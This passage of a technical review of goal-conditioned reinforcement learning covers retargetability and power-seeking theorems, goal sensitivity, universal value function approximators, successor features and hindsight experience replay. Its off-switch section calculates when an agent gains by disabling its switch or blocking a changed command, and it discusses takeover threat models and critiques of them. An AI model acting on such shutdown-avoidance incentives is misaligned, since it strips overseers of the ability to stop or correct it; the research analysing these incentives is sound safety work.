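The result depends on what the permutation shuffles. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player has five possible first moves. If a procedure picks its first move by looking up a reward for each move, it is fourfold retargetable away from "down", so most settings of the rewards favour one of the other four. But if the rewards are attached to later situations in the game, and every first move except "down" is fatal, most settings favour "down", because the player can reach far more situations alive than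 dead. Goals given as states fall under the second case.

### From a training process to a trained network

The Pac-Man example carries over to goal-conditioned agents if each command is an ending to reach. A command then assigns a utility of 1 to one ending and 0 to the other two. Shuffling these utilities can produce only the three commands, so the orbit has three members. One command requires death and two require staying alive. With one fatal ending and 99 others, 99 of the 100 commands would require staying alive. For an agent that can carry out every command, the theorem reduces to counting the goals that require survival. The earlier maze example is milder. With three moves left at A2, east is a correct first move for all eight commands, and south is correct for only four.

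For agents that learn, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process. The parameter θ is the reward function. Training involves some randomness, and f(A | θ) is the probability that a policy trained on θ ends up in A. A designer retargets the system by changing the reward function and training again, so the trained policy doesn't need an input for changing its target.

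A goal-conditioned network takes its target as an input, so f(A | g) can describe a single trained network. The definition permits this because it requires only a function from settings to numbers. Retargetability is much easier to check for a network than for a training process, because it takes only a few episodes with a different g rather than a training run for each reward function.

In both cases, retargetability depends on competence. DQN, an early deep Q-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward for items in other rooms can get it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli contrast it with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and receives a reward for each item it holds at the end. If that algorithm stays in the first room, where there is a key, the key must be worth more than the sword further on. Swapping the two rewards sends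 it to get the sword. They speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can retarget them, and they expect retargetability to increase as algorithms improve. Likewise, no command will send a goal-conditioned network to a room it has never learned to reach.

The theorem applies whether or not an agent follows its commands. For example, a Pac-Man agent might misread every command, so that "ghost" sends it to the cherry, "cherry" to the apple and "apple" to the ghost. Two of the three commands still lead to survival, and the agent is still twofold retargetable. The goal sensitivity measure can distinguish this agent from one that follows its commands.

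### Goal sensitivity

Let J(g | g′) be the agent's score for goal g when its command is g′. Modirshanechi and colleagues call a policy *consistent* if, from every starting state, it does at least as well at each goal when commanded to pursue it as when commanded to pursue any other:

J(g | g) ≥ J(g | g′) for every g and g′

Goal sensitivity, C, is the average size of this advantage. With N states, each equally likely to be the goal,

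C = (1/N²) × the sum over all g and g′ of [J(g | g) − J(g | g′)]

Suppose there are four states and the agent is trained on the exact-timing objective, which rewards it only for being at g at a set step. At that step, it is at the commanded state 70% of the time and at each of the other three 10% of the time. Its score for a goal is 0.7 when the command names that goal. When the command is random, the score averages (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.25, so the sensitivity is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. An agent that ignores its command is at a randomly chosen goal 25% of the time and has a sensitivity of 0. A perfect agent has a sensitivity of 0.75 rather than 1, because a random command names the right goal 25% of the time.

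The 0.25 does not depend on how the misses are distributed. Whatever the command, the agent is in exactly one state at the set step, so its chances of being in the four states add up to 1 and average 0.25. The same reasoning works for the persistent objective, which rewards every step spent at g. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore prove that for both objectives

average performance = C + 1/N

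When goals are equally likely, training an agent to reach them is thus the same as training it to be sensitive to its commands. The agent that misreads every command has an average performance of 0, and so a sensitivity of −1/N. Its errors are easy to correct from outside by changing the commands, in this case by giving the command "ghost" to get the cherry. The paper proves that, given a fixed set of skills, choosing the best-performing skill for each start and goal always gives a consistent policy.

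Because sensitivity is an average, it can hide a command that always fails. Suppose an agent commanded to reach any of the first three of four goals succeeds 93⅓% of the time and otherwise ends up at the fourth, but never reaches the fourth when commanded to. Its sensitivity is again 0.45, but it is not consistent, because it is more likely to reach the fourth goal under any other command than under the command to go there. A user who needs to know whether a particular command works has to test that command.

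Performance and sensitivity also differ when some goals are more common than others. Suppose 70% of commands are for one popular state and 10% are for each of the others. An agent that ignores its commands and always goes to the popular state succeeds 70% of the time, the same as the obedient agent in the first example. Its sensitivity is 0, while the obedient agent's is about 0.29 with these commands. In general, Modirshanechi and colleagues show that average performance exceeds sensitivity by an amount between the probability of the rarest goal and that of the most common goal. A high success rate on an uneven set of commands is therefore weak evidence that anyone can redirect the agent.

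For the opportunity-window objective, which rewards first arrival within a time limit, performance and sensitivity are less closely linked, even with equally likely goals. An agent can pass through several states in one attempt, so its scores for different goals can add up to more than 1. Performance is at least N/(N − 1) times the sensitivity, but the most sensitive policy may not be the best. For example, suppose an agent on a river bank has two steps and no discount, and the other states are a pit, an island and the far bank. It can reliably stay put, enter the pit, or walk to the island and from there to the far bank. It can also leap straight to the far bank, with a 10% chance of landing in the pit. If it walks via the island, it reaches all four goals every time, for a performance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.69. Leaping lowers performance to 0.975 but raises sensitivity to 0.725, because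 the agent no longer visits the island when its goal is the far bank.

The environment limits sensitivity to a maximum, C*, because no policy can respond to a command it cannot carry out. In a deterministic environment with exact timing, C* = (R − 1)/N, where R is the number of states the agent can reach. At A2 with three moves left, the agent can reach all eight squares, so C* is 7/8, or 0.875. After a move south, it can reach four, so C* falls to 3/8, or 0.375.

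Turner and Tadepalli say that a policy seeks power when it moves to states with a high optimal value, averaged over a wide range of reward functions. If those reward functions are equally likely "reach g" goals, the average optimal value under the persistent and exact-timing objectives is C* + 1/N. In that sense, an agent has a lot of power in a state from which it can carry out many different commands. A robot's owner has a reason to want it in such states, but the robot's objective for a single g gives it no reason to be in them beyond what reaching g requires.

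### An off-switch before and after arrival

A Pac-Man agent cannot continue once the game ends, but most goal-conditioned agents keep running after they reach their goal. Whether they then gain anything by staying switched on depends on the objective. Modirshanechi and colleagues do not discuss off-switches, but their definitions are enough to calculate this gain.

Suppose the agent is at g and can stay there, the discount factor is 0.99, and there is a 1% chance before each step that someone switches it off for good. Once off, it no longer counts as being at g. The persistent objective multiplies each step's reward by 1 − γ, or 0.01, and both the discount and the risk shrink later rewards, so the value of staying at g is

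0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + …) ≈ 0.50

If the agent disables the switch, its value is 1. Doing so is worthwhile even if the agent has to leave g for up to 34 steps, assuming the risk lasts for the whole detour.

Under the window objective, the agent collects its whole reward when it first reaches g, so it then gains nothing by disabling the switch. The exact-timing objective gives an intermediate incentive to disable it. An agent that arrives ten steps early must still be running and at g at the set step, so its value is 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, with the switch working and 1 without it. After the set step, the agent gains nothing by disabling the switch.

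A first-arrival agent has a reason to disable the switch on the way to g. Suppose it is 100 steps away, there is no time limit, and disabling the switch takes one step. The discount and the risk together reduce its value to about 0.14 if it leaves the switch alone, compared with 0.36 if it disables the switch first. With these numbers, disabling the switch gives a higher value whenever the agent is three or more steps from the goal.

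These results depend on how g is defined. If the goal is a box's position, and the box stays put when the robot arm loses power, then f_g still holds after switch-off. A persistent objective that keeps counting those steps gives the arm no incentive to prevent switch-off once the box is in place. The calculation also assumes a goal that is satisfied whether or not the switch works. If g were a complete description of the state, including a working switch, disabling the switch would take the agent out of g. The theorem that the persistent and unlimited-window objectives share their best stationary policies assumes that the goal is a single state, so the example does not contradict it.

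The sign of the reward also matters. In the box-pushing task of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the reward is −1 for each step the box is out of place and 0 otherwise. If switching the arm off ended the episode, an arm that had not yet placed the box would avoid further penalties, so it would have a reason to press the switch itself. An arm whose box was already in place would lose nothing by being switched off. Rewards of −1 and 0 rank policies the same way as rewards of 0 and 1 when every episode has the same length, but not when some can end early.

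A change of command can have the same effect as the switch. If the agent is still rewarded under the persistent objective for g, and there is a 1% chance per step that a user permanently sends it somewhere else, the agent's value is again about 0.50. It therefore gains by blocking the new command. A designer can remove this incentive by rewarding the agent for carrying out its current command, but an agent that could influence its commands would then do best by obtaining easy ones.

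This analysis concerns what the objective rewards. A network will learn to disable a switch only if its observations include some sign of the switch, its actions can affect the switch, and disabling it brought higher returns in training. A network trained in a simulated maze with no switch would therefore not learn to disable one.

### Whether the counts predict behaviour

Users do not choose goals at random. If a user only asks Pac-Man for fruit, every command requires survival, while none do if a tester only asks for the ghost. Two in three is the share of possible commands that require survival, and it depends on how finely the designer divides up the endings.

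Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point with an example called Dreamland. He mainly criticizes the 2021 theorem by Turner, Smith and colleagues, but expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad argues that either adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, comparing the number of states inside and outside Dreamland was never a good guide to what an agent would do.

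The second reading is clearly better for commanded goals. If 97 sheep-counting endings were added to Pac-Man's three, 97 of the 100 possible commands would send him to Dreamland, but a user who wanted a cherry would still ask for a cherry.

Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding crimes such as blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes creates many more shuffled versions that favour crime, but doesn't make him any likelier to commit one. In his view, much the same is true of an agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values that is trained in a reasonable environment.

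This objection is weaker for an agent whose goal is an input. The shuffled versions of "reach the cherry" are "reach the apple" and "reach the ghost", and a user can give either command to the same network. But there is also less need to count settings for such an agent. Turner and Tadepalli present their theorem as a way to reason about most settings when working out the decision for each one is impractical. When the goal is commanded, an analyst can often check directly whether that g, under the given objective, rewards staying switched on. The off-switch calculation does this without assuming anything about how users pick goals.

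Thorstad's third objection is that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A goal-conditioned agent has no such competing values unless the designer puts them into the reward or the goal. Without them, nothing in the objective counts against disabling the off switch if doing so raises the score for g. Today's box-pushing arms are safe in this respect because they can do so little, and Turner and Tadepalli likewise attribute the present lack of danger to agents' inability to learn such complex behaviour.

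The theorems about reward functions also do not establish whether a trained network pursues the reward it was trained on. To address this, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Rewards for touching the coin and for reaching the end are both in the set, although different behaviour is optimal under each once somebody moves the coin.

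They then suppose that the agent enters a new state from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down, and the others let it carry on. Rewards for unseen states had no effect on training, so shuffling them gives another reward function compatible with training. If shutdown is optimal under one such function, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit indefinitely makes carrying on better, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. If n states can play this role, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

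A state qualifies if the discounted number of visits to it exceeds 1. A state where the agent can stay indefinitely qualifies if the agent can reach it within 22 steps at a discount factor of 0.9, or within 459 steps at 0.99. A higher discount factor therefore raises n, and with it the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, the sets of states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and no training state is reachable from the new one. Some of these fail in ordinary goal-conditioned tasks. For example, the box-pushing reward is negative. The last assumption fails when an agent is sent to an unfamiliar corner of a familiar maze, because it can walk back to squares it saw in training.

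The disagreement depends on whether training selects at random among compatible goals, which Thorstad denies. In CoinRun, it's easy to see why an agent would learn to run to the end of the level, and the reason isn't that all compatible goals were equally likely. But training that favours some compatible goals over others may still not favour the ones the designer intended. Mathematics cannot settle which targets a given training method favours. That takes experiments that change the command, or move the thing it refers to, and record where the agent goes.

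### Whose goal it is

If the target comes from outside and can change at any time, it is not obvious that the network has a goal. One could equally say that the user has the goal and the network is a tool for achieving it.

*FAQ*, a question-and-answer essay on the forum LessWrong, calls a system *goal agnostic* if it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour is extremely unlikely to come from a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction. The main candidates are language models trained only to predict text. Such a model can continue a story about a schemer or a saint, depending on the prompt, without favouring any state of the world. The essay explicitly excludes optimisers whose goal somebody can swap, which is a fair description of goal-conditioned agents.

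*FAQ* shows why the distinction matters with an example in which a switch determines which of two agents runs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The combined system has no unconditional preferences, so it meets the first half of the definition. It is still dangerous, because once someone flips the switch to DevilBot, DevilBot probably won't allow anyone to flip it back.

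A goal-conditioned network has a command for every goal but none for InertBot. A random command always produces an agent that tries to bring about some state, so whether the network meets the second half of the definition depends on how capable it is. The closest command to "do nothing" is the state the agent is already in. Under a persistent objective, however, this is the case in which disabling the off-switch raises the value from 0.50 to 1.

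The comments under *FAQ* suggest that the question is better put as where to draw the boundary of the agent. A thermostat has no preference about temperature until it is set to one, such as 72 degrees. Likewise, the network favours no particular state until it is combined with a command, such as one to reach C1. On this view the goal belongs to the network and command together, for as long as the command lasts. The user chooses the target, and training gives the network the ability to recognise and reach it.

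Training can also give a network dispositions that no command controls. *FAQ* argues that as a predictor learns to imitate more and more different agents, the preferences they all share shrink towards nothing. The same should hold for the final targets of a network trained on many goals, since no square in the maze is the right destination for every command. But the same means can serve every command. From A2 with three moves left, east is a correct first move for all eight commands, so the network could learn to move east there without regard to g, and its training would never correct this. If nearly every goal in training required the agent to keep running, it could likewise learn to keep running, and a new command would change its destination but not that habit.

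## Simulation experiments with universal value function approximators

A network can pursue a goal only if training has taught it how, and no agent can practise every goal from every starting point. Schaul and colleagues designed the *universal value function approximator* (UVFA), a single network for all states and goals, to estimate values for state-goal combinations it had not seen in training. In 2015 they tested it on small grid worlds and the video game Ms Pacman, mainly to see whether it gave good estimates for goals it had not trained on.

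### What the network estimates

A UVFA can estimate either the Q-function, Q(s, a, g), or V(s, g), the return from state s for an agent that acts as well as possible for goal g. Each goal defines its own rewards and discounts, which Schaul and colleagues call *pseudo-rewards* and *pseudo-discounts*. In most of their experiments the goal is a single state. The pseudo-reward is then 1 for entering g and 0 for any other move, and the pseudo-discount is 0 at g and equal to the environment's discount everywhere else. A discount of 0 cancels all later reward, so in the calculation the task ends at g, even if the agent keeps moving.

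This is the first-arrival objective with no time limit, so the values in the eight-square maze are the same as before: 1 for a goal one move away, 0.9 for a goal two moves away, and so on.

The definition also allows goals that are sets of states, regions of space, or arbitrary reward functions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, still defines a goal by a vector that describes it, a reward function, and a function that determines when to stop. A UVFA's goals therefore need not be about states, but they are in these experiments because the designers chose to reward entry into g.

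### Joined inputs and separate embeddings

The simplest design joins the descriptions of the state s and the goal g and feeds them into one network. The two-stream alternative uses one network to turn the state into an *embedding* φ(s), a list of n numbers, and another to turn the goal into an embedding ψ(g) of the same length. A simple function h then combines the two embeddings into one value. Usually h is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results.

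When goals are states, the two networks can share their first layers, so that each can use what the other learns about a place. If the distance from s to g always equals the distance from g to s, a single network can produce both embeddings.

With a joined input, the goal can affect every step of the computation. In the two-stream design, φ has to summarise the state without information about the goal. But two streams allow a faster training method, which treats the problem as filling in a table.

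### Completing a table of values

The table has a row for each state and a column for each goal. Suppose the agent in the maze knows five of the nine values for these starts and goals:

| Start | Goal B2 | Goal C2 | Goal C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | ? | ? |
| A2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| A3 | ? | 0.81 | ? |

The first stage of training is a *low-rank factorization*. It looks for short embeddings whose dot products reproduce the known entries. Here one number per embedding is enough. Set A2's number to 1. The middle row then gives 1 for goal B2, 0.9 for C2 and 0.81 for C1. A1's number must be 0.9, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, and A3's must also be 0.9, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Multiplying the numbers fills the gaps:

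| Start | Goal B2 (1) | Goal C2 (0.9) | Goal C1 (0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0.9) | 0.90 | **0.81** | **0.73** |
| A2 (1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| A3 (0.9) | **0.90** | 0.81 | **0.73** |

All four new values are correct, although the agent had no data on getting from A1 to C1. The method works because, from every start in the table, a shortest route to each goal passes through A2. Each value is therefore a factor for getting to A2 times a factor for getting from A2 to the goal.

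Goal B3 breaks this pattern. A1 and A3 have the same number, but A3 is next to B3 (value 1) and A1 is three moves away (value 0.81). Adding a second number to each embedding makes it possible to represent this difference. The length of the embeddings is called the *rank*, and with a low rank the factorization has to capture regularities rather than memorise entries.

The factorization ignores the descriptions of states and goals, so it provides no embedding for a goal that has no column. The second stage therefore uses regression to train φ to map each state's description to the embedding that the factorization assigned to it, and trains ψ to do the same for goals. Given the description of a new goal, ψ can then produce an embedding, and its dot product with each state's embedding gives a value for that state. An optional third stage trains both networks together on the values themselves.

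Schaul and colleagues compared this method with ordinary regression in Lava World, a grid world where touching lava is fatal, doors teleport the agent to the next room, and the agent observes only the room it is in. With two rooms of seven by seven squares, two-stage training was about ten times faster. Their slides give a speedup of 10 to 100 times. These comparisons exclude the computation for the factorization, which was orders of magnitude less than for the regression.

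### Tests with the correct values supplied

In the first set of experiments, Schaul and colleagues calculated the correct values and trained the network on some of them. They measured the error in its estimates of the rest, and the *policy quality*, which is the discounted reward an agent earns by acting on the network's estimates, averaged over all starting states. Policy quality was scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. The agent chose actions with higher estimated values more often, but not always, so that a nearly right policy would get partial credit.

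The simplest test was table completion, in which states and goals had labels but no other description. In a maze of four rooms, policy quality reached the optimal level at a low rank, while the values kept improving as the rank rose. Rough values can be enough because an agent only needs to order its options correctly. With a rank of 3, one of the numbers seemed to distinguish corners from the interior of rooms, and the other two together seemed to identify the room. Schaul and colleagues then fixed the rank at 7 and hid up to 80% of the entries. Policy quality declined gradually as they hid more. This tested unseen pairs of states and goals but not unseen goals, because the factorization cannot estimate values for a column with no entries.

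Schaul and colleagues tested *interpolation* by withholding whole goals from training. In a one-room Lava World, where states and goals were grids of pixels, they trained on a random half of all possible goals and tested on the other half. They report that the values for the held-out goals reached "a useful level of quality". Because the split was random, most held-out goals were close to a goal from training. In a three-room version, they continued training on the new goals, and the network needed about 1,000 samples to do well on them, compared with about 100,000 for a network that started from scratch.

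*Extrapolation* was harder. In the four-room maze, the training goals were all in three rooms and the test goals were all in the fourth. Policy quality on the test goals was 24%, plus or minus 8, which is clearly better than random but far from optimal. We can't tell from such an average whether the agent reached most goals slowly or reached some quickly and others never.

The fourth room was new only as a place for goals, although the slides describe this as extrapolation to an "unseen fourth room". The training data included its squares as states from which to reach goals elsewhere. Schaul and colleagues relied on this when they let φ and ψ share layers, so that what the network learned about a square as a starting point could carry over to the same square as a destination. Sharing layers would not have helped in this way if the agent had never encountered the fourth room.

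All three tests began with training goals that had already been solved, so they can show that values for different goals have a common structure and that a network can capture it. They can't show that an agent could collect the necessary experience by itself, because they didn't involve exploration. The grids were also small and fully mapped, and each goal was a single state. The problem is harder for a robot arm that must put a box in a given place, where countless arm postures would satisfy the goal.

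### Learning from a Horde

To train a UVFA from experience, Schaul and colleagues first used a Horde, which has a separate learner, called a demon, for each training goal. The demons' estimates fill a table with one row for each recorded move and one column for each goal. Factorization and regression proceed as before, producing a network that is trained on the demons' estimates but can also take goals that no demon was trained on.

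In a three-room Lava World with 12 demons, the mean squared error was 0.6 on the training goals and 0.4 on 25 unseen ones. Values in this task lie between 0 and 1, and a constant guess of 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25, so these figures are presumably on a different scale. Still, the network's error was no higher on the unseen goals than on the training goals. The approximation became reasonable only once the demons had enough experience.

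For Ms Pacman, each goal was to eat a particular pellet, specified by its position on the screen. The experimenters trained 150 demons directly on screen images, used 29 of them to train the UVFA, and compared its values for five other pellets with those of the demons trained on those pellets. The maps of values look similar. In both sets of maps, the far left and far right of the screen are treated as close together because hidden passages connect them, although this closeness can't be inferred from the coordinates alone.

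The Ms Pacman result is better evidence about the UVFA's value estimates than about the agent's behaviour. Schaul and colleagues mention only "preliminary, non-quantitative experiments" on how well the agent acted, and call its policy decent. The demons' values are also estimates, so a close match between them and the UVFA's values shows that the UVFA reproduced what a larger Horde would have learned, including its mistakes.

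### Learning from the network's own estimates

A UVFA can also learn without demons, through *bootstrapping*, in which the network's estimate for the next state helps to correct its estimate for the current one. After a move from s to s′ by action a, the training algorithm picks a goal g and applies a version of Q-learning:

Q(s, a, g) ← α [r_g + γ_g max Q(s′, a′, g)] + (1 − α) Q(s, a, g)

Here r_g is the pseudo-reward, γ_g is the pseudo-discount at s′, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the agent moves east from A2 to B2. For goal C1, the target in square brackets is 0.81, as in the Bellman equation. With α = 0.1, an old estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.531. For goal B2, the same move gives a pseudo-reward of 1 and a pseudo-discount of 0, so the target is 1.

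In a table, each update changes one entry. In a network, it changes weights that affect the estimates for other states and goals, including the ones that will supply the next targets. Taking the maximum also favours whichever estimate is too high. Errors can therefore feed on themselves, and Schaul and colleagues found that learning tended to become unstable. Smaller learning rates helped, at the cost of speed. Their other remedy was to replace the dot product with

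h = γ^(distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g))

The estimated value is always between 0 and 1, the range of the true values, so it cannot grow without limit. The distance between embeddings represents the number of moves to the goal.

They tested this version in a two-room Lava World of ten by ten squares, with 10,000 updates and some of the state-goal pairs held out. The network generalised well when trained on at least about a quarter of the pairs, though it did not reach optimal quality. Together with table completion, this is their best evidence that a UVFA can generalise to state-goal pairs absent from training. It is weaker evidence about new goals, since a held-out pair may include a goal the network was trained on from other states.

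The instability has persisted. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trained a network on every goal at once, and its Q-values often diverged until the researchers constrained them to between 0 and 1.

Even without divergence, bootstrapping can give results that vary widely between training runs. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained a goal-conditioned value function 20 times on an open 8×8 grid, changing only the random seed. Training drew goals from the whole grid, so none were new at test time. Averaged over all starts and goals, the agents succeeded 44% of the time, but individual runs ranged from 26% to 67%. More practice on goals at the edges raised the average only to 46%.

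Dash traced the agent's path from every square under each command. Some paths ended at the goal, while others stopped at a different square or looped. Many failures were apparent right next to the goal. If the agent would step onto the goal from at most half of the neighbouring squares, the command usually had a low success rate. This rule identified 93% of the low-success goals, and 92% of the goals it identified were low-success.

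### Universal successor features

A UVFA's ability to generalise to new goals relies on similar goals having similar values. *Successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues developed in 2017, rely instead on actions having the same effects whatever the agent's goal. The designer chooses some *features*, which are events that might matter, such as picking up an object or knocking into something. A task is a list of weights, w, that says how good or bad each event is. The successor features of a policy, ψ(s, a), are the expected discounted amounts of each event if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. The policy's Q-value for any task is the dot product of ψ(s, a) and w.

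For example, suppose one policy takes a short route to some fruit and another goes the long way round a puddle. Their successor features are (0.9, 1) and (0.7, 0), where the first number is for fruit and the second for puddles. If only fruit matters, w is (1, 0) and the short route is better, by 0.9 to 0.7. If the user adds a penalty of 0.5 for puddles, the short route's value falls to 0.4 while the long one's stays at 0.7. The agent can switch to the long route without further training. Choosing the best action under any of the stored policies in this way is called *generalised policy improvement*.

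Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, combined this method with the UVFA. Their network takes a state, an action and a policy description z, and outputs the successor features of that policy. The value is then

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

In a UVFA, the goal determines both the agent's task and its behaviour. Borsa and colleagues use separate variables, w for the task and z for the behaviour. When the agent gets a new task w, it can consider several values of z. If it considers only z = w, it generalises as a UVFA does, and if it considers only the tasks it trained on, it generalises by reusing old policies. It can also consider both and take the best action found across all of them. They demonstrated the approach in a three-dimensional environment that the agent navigated from first-person images.

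Goals given as states are a special case of tasks defined by weights on features, with one feature for entering each state and a weight of 1 on the target. Successor features keep accumulating after the agent arrives, so this gives the persistent objective, which counts every entry into the target rather than only the first. More general weights can also reward or penalize actions and events along the way. This makes the agent easier to redirect in some respects, but its commands then specify more than a target state.

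Borsa and colleagues also bound how far the agent can fall short of the best possible return. One term depends on the distance between the new task and the nearest one the agent considers, and the other on the errors in its successor features. When goals are single states, the first term makes the bound uninformative if the agent considers only old goals. Each goal's weight vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so any two goals are √2 apart, whether they are neighbouring squares or at opposite ends of the maze. With a discount factor of 0.9, this term alone allows a shortfall of at least 28, although the largest possible return is 10. If the agent also considers z = w, the first term is zero, but the bound then depends on how accurate the network is for a goal it has never trained on. Like a UVFA, the network must rely on the new goal being similar to those it has trained on.

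Both methods assume that the environment stays the same. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption by also describing the environment's responses as a weighted mixture of known patterns, such as movement over surfaces with different amounts of friction. On unseen combinations of reward and dynamics in a grid world, their method had a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. A version trained only on varied dynamics reached 91.3%, and one trained only on varied rewards reached 86.8%, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on varied dynamics.

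### Hierarchical versions

Long tasks are often easier to learn in parts. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an *option* is a policy for part of a task, such as "go to the door", together with a rule for when to stop. The agent uses a high-level value function to choose an option and a low-level one to choose actions within it. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) gives both functions a goal as an input. The table of values for choosing options therefore has three dimensions (states, goals and options), and the table for choosing actions has four. Arora factorizes these tables into a separate embedding for each dimension and trains a network to produce each one.

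Arora repeated the four-room experiment with 25 training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. The hierarchical version reached the unseen goals in about the optimal number of steps, while the UVFA baseline took longer and varied more. The agent had started episodes in all four rooms during training, so here, too, the fourth room was new only as a destination. The test also covered only three unseen goals, with ten episodes each.

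Arora's baseline is a UVFA inside the same hierarchy that has to represent state, option and action in one embedding, so this result does not show that a hierarchy is better than the original UVFA. Testing whether the options themselves help would require a comparison with an agent that had no options. Bootstrapping was again "highly unstable". It worked for the hierarchical version at a low learning rate, but Arora could not use it to train the baseline's low-level value function.

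### Where the idea is used in 2025 and 2026

Value functions that take a goal as an input are now standard, and researchers often use them for purposes other than choosing actions directly. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that chooses between several policies by predicting where each would lead and scoring the predicted states with a single V(s, g). For mazes and for moving objects, the score is a distance between embeddings. For puzzles in which each button also toggles its neighbours, the system estimates the value directly, because the number of presses still needed does not rise steadily with that distance. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* recommends universal value function approximators for tracking set-points in industrial process control. *First-Order Representation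 Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) applies goal-conditioned Q-values to states and goals written as logical statements.

In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) represent a goal by its distance from every state, which is in effect that goal's column in the table of values. A full column is too long for most environments, so they train a two-stream value function with a dot product, keep the goal's embedding, and give it to a separate policy as the description of the goal. On 13 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this raised the average score from 34 with the raw goal to 41. Using the dot-product function to choose actions worked less well on five of the six tasks where they tried it. They suggest that the function is expressive enough to describe a goal but not always to control a robot.

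Their results also qualify the early preference for two streams. On two button puzzles with camera images, a network that received the state and goal images together scored 22 and 65, while one that processed them separately scored 0 on both. It is difficult for a network to compare two images button by button if it has to compress each one first. *DAGR* (2026) keeps the separate encoders and the dot product, but adjusts the goal's embedding according to the current state.

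Matthews and colleagues returned to learning about all goals at once, as Kaelbling's tables and the Horde did. Their main test environment is Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting. It generates a new world for each episode, so an exact target state would be meaningless. The 512 goals are instead conditions such as having five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. Their network, LEO, takes only the state as input and outputs Q-values for every goal together. Updating all 512 goals slowed training by 34%, whereas repeating each update separately for every goal was 264 times slower than LEO.

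LEO made progress on hard goals but was often worse than a UVFA-style network on easy ones, probably because it has to divide its capacity among all the goals. It also can't accept a goal that isn't on its list. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained the two networks together, with LEO as the teacher, much as the demons had taught the original UVFA. The combination did better than either alone. For example, the UVFA-style network never succeeded at collecting one piece of coal when it trained by itself. When the two trained together, LEO learned a clumsy way to get coal, and the UVFA-style network learned from LEO's successes and ended up better than LEO. Most episodes in Craftax fail to reach the commanded goal, so a network that learns only about that goal learns very little from them.

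## Simulation experiments with hindsight experience replay

*Hindsight experience replay* (HER) is another way to learn from episodes that miss their commanded goal. Unlike the Horde and LEO, it needs no fixed list of goals, because it takes its extra goals from what the agent achieved. It is now the usual way to relabel experience when the reward is binary.

### A reward that never changes

Andrychowicz and colleagues motivate the method with a puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, and action i flips bit i. Each episode lasts n steps and has a random starting row and a random target row. The reward is −1 for each step on which the row doesn't match the target. A person would solve this immediately by flipping the bits that differ.

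With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, and an episode visits at most 41 of them. An untrained agent's moves don't depend on the target, so its chance of hitting the target in one episode is at most about 1 in 27 billion. Over a million episodes, its chance of succeeding even once is only about 1 in 27,000.

Every reward the agent sees is therefore −1, and a constant Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on such data. With the paper's discount factor of 0.98, the constant is −50, because −1 + 0.98 × (−50) = −50. All actions then have the same value for every target, and more data of the same kind won't change that. Bonuses for visiting new states don't help either, because the agent could keep finding new rows for billions of episodes without learning anything about how to reach a particular one.

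In the experiment, DQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm, solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with HER. At 13 bits, an untrained agent reaches the target about once in 600 episodes, which gives it something to learn from. At 50 bits, there are about a quadrillion possible targets, so almost all the targets in a test are ones the agent has never been given. The agent therefore does reach unseen goals, but this is an easy case because the same rule, flipping a bit that differs from the target, works for all of them.

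### The algorithm, and one failed episode

HER adds one step to ordinary training from a *replay buffer*, which is a store of past moves:

1. Draw a starting state and a commanded goal g.
2. Run the current policy with g as its input, adding some randomness so that it explores.
3. Store every move with g and the reward it earned for g.
4. Choose one or more *hindsight goals* from what the agent achieved, using the achieved-goal mapping m. For each hindsight goal g′, store every move again with g′ in place of g, and recompute the reward with the predicate for g′.
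5. Draw random batches of moves from the buffer, update the network on them, and start again.

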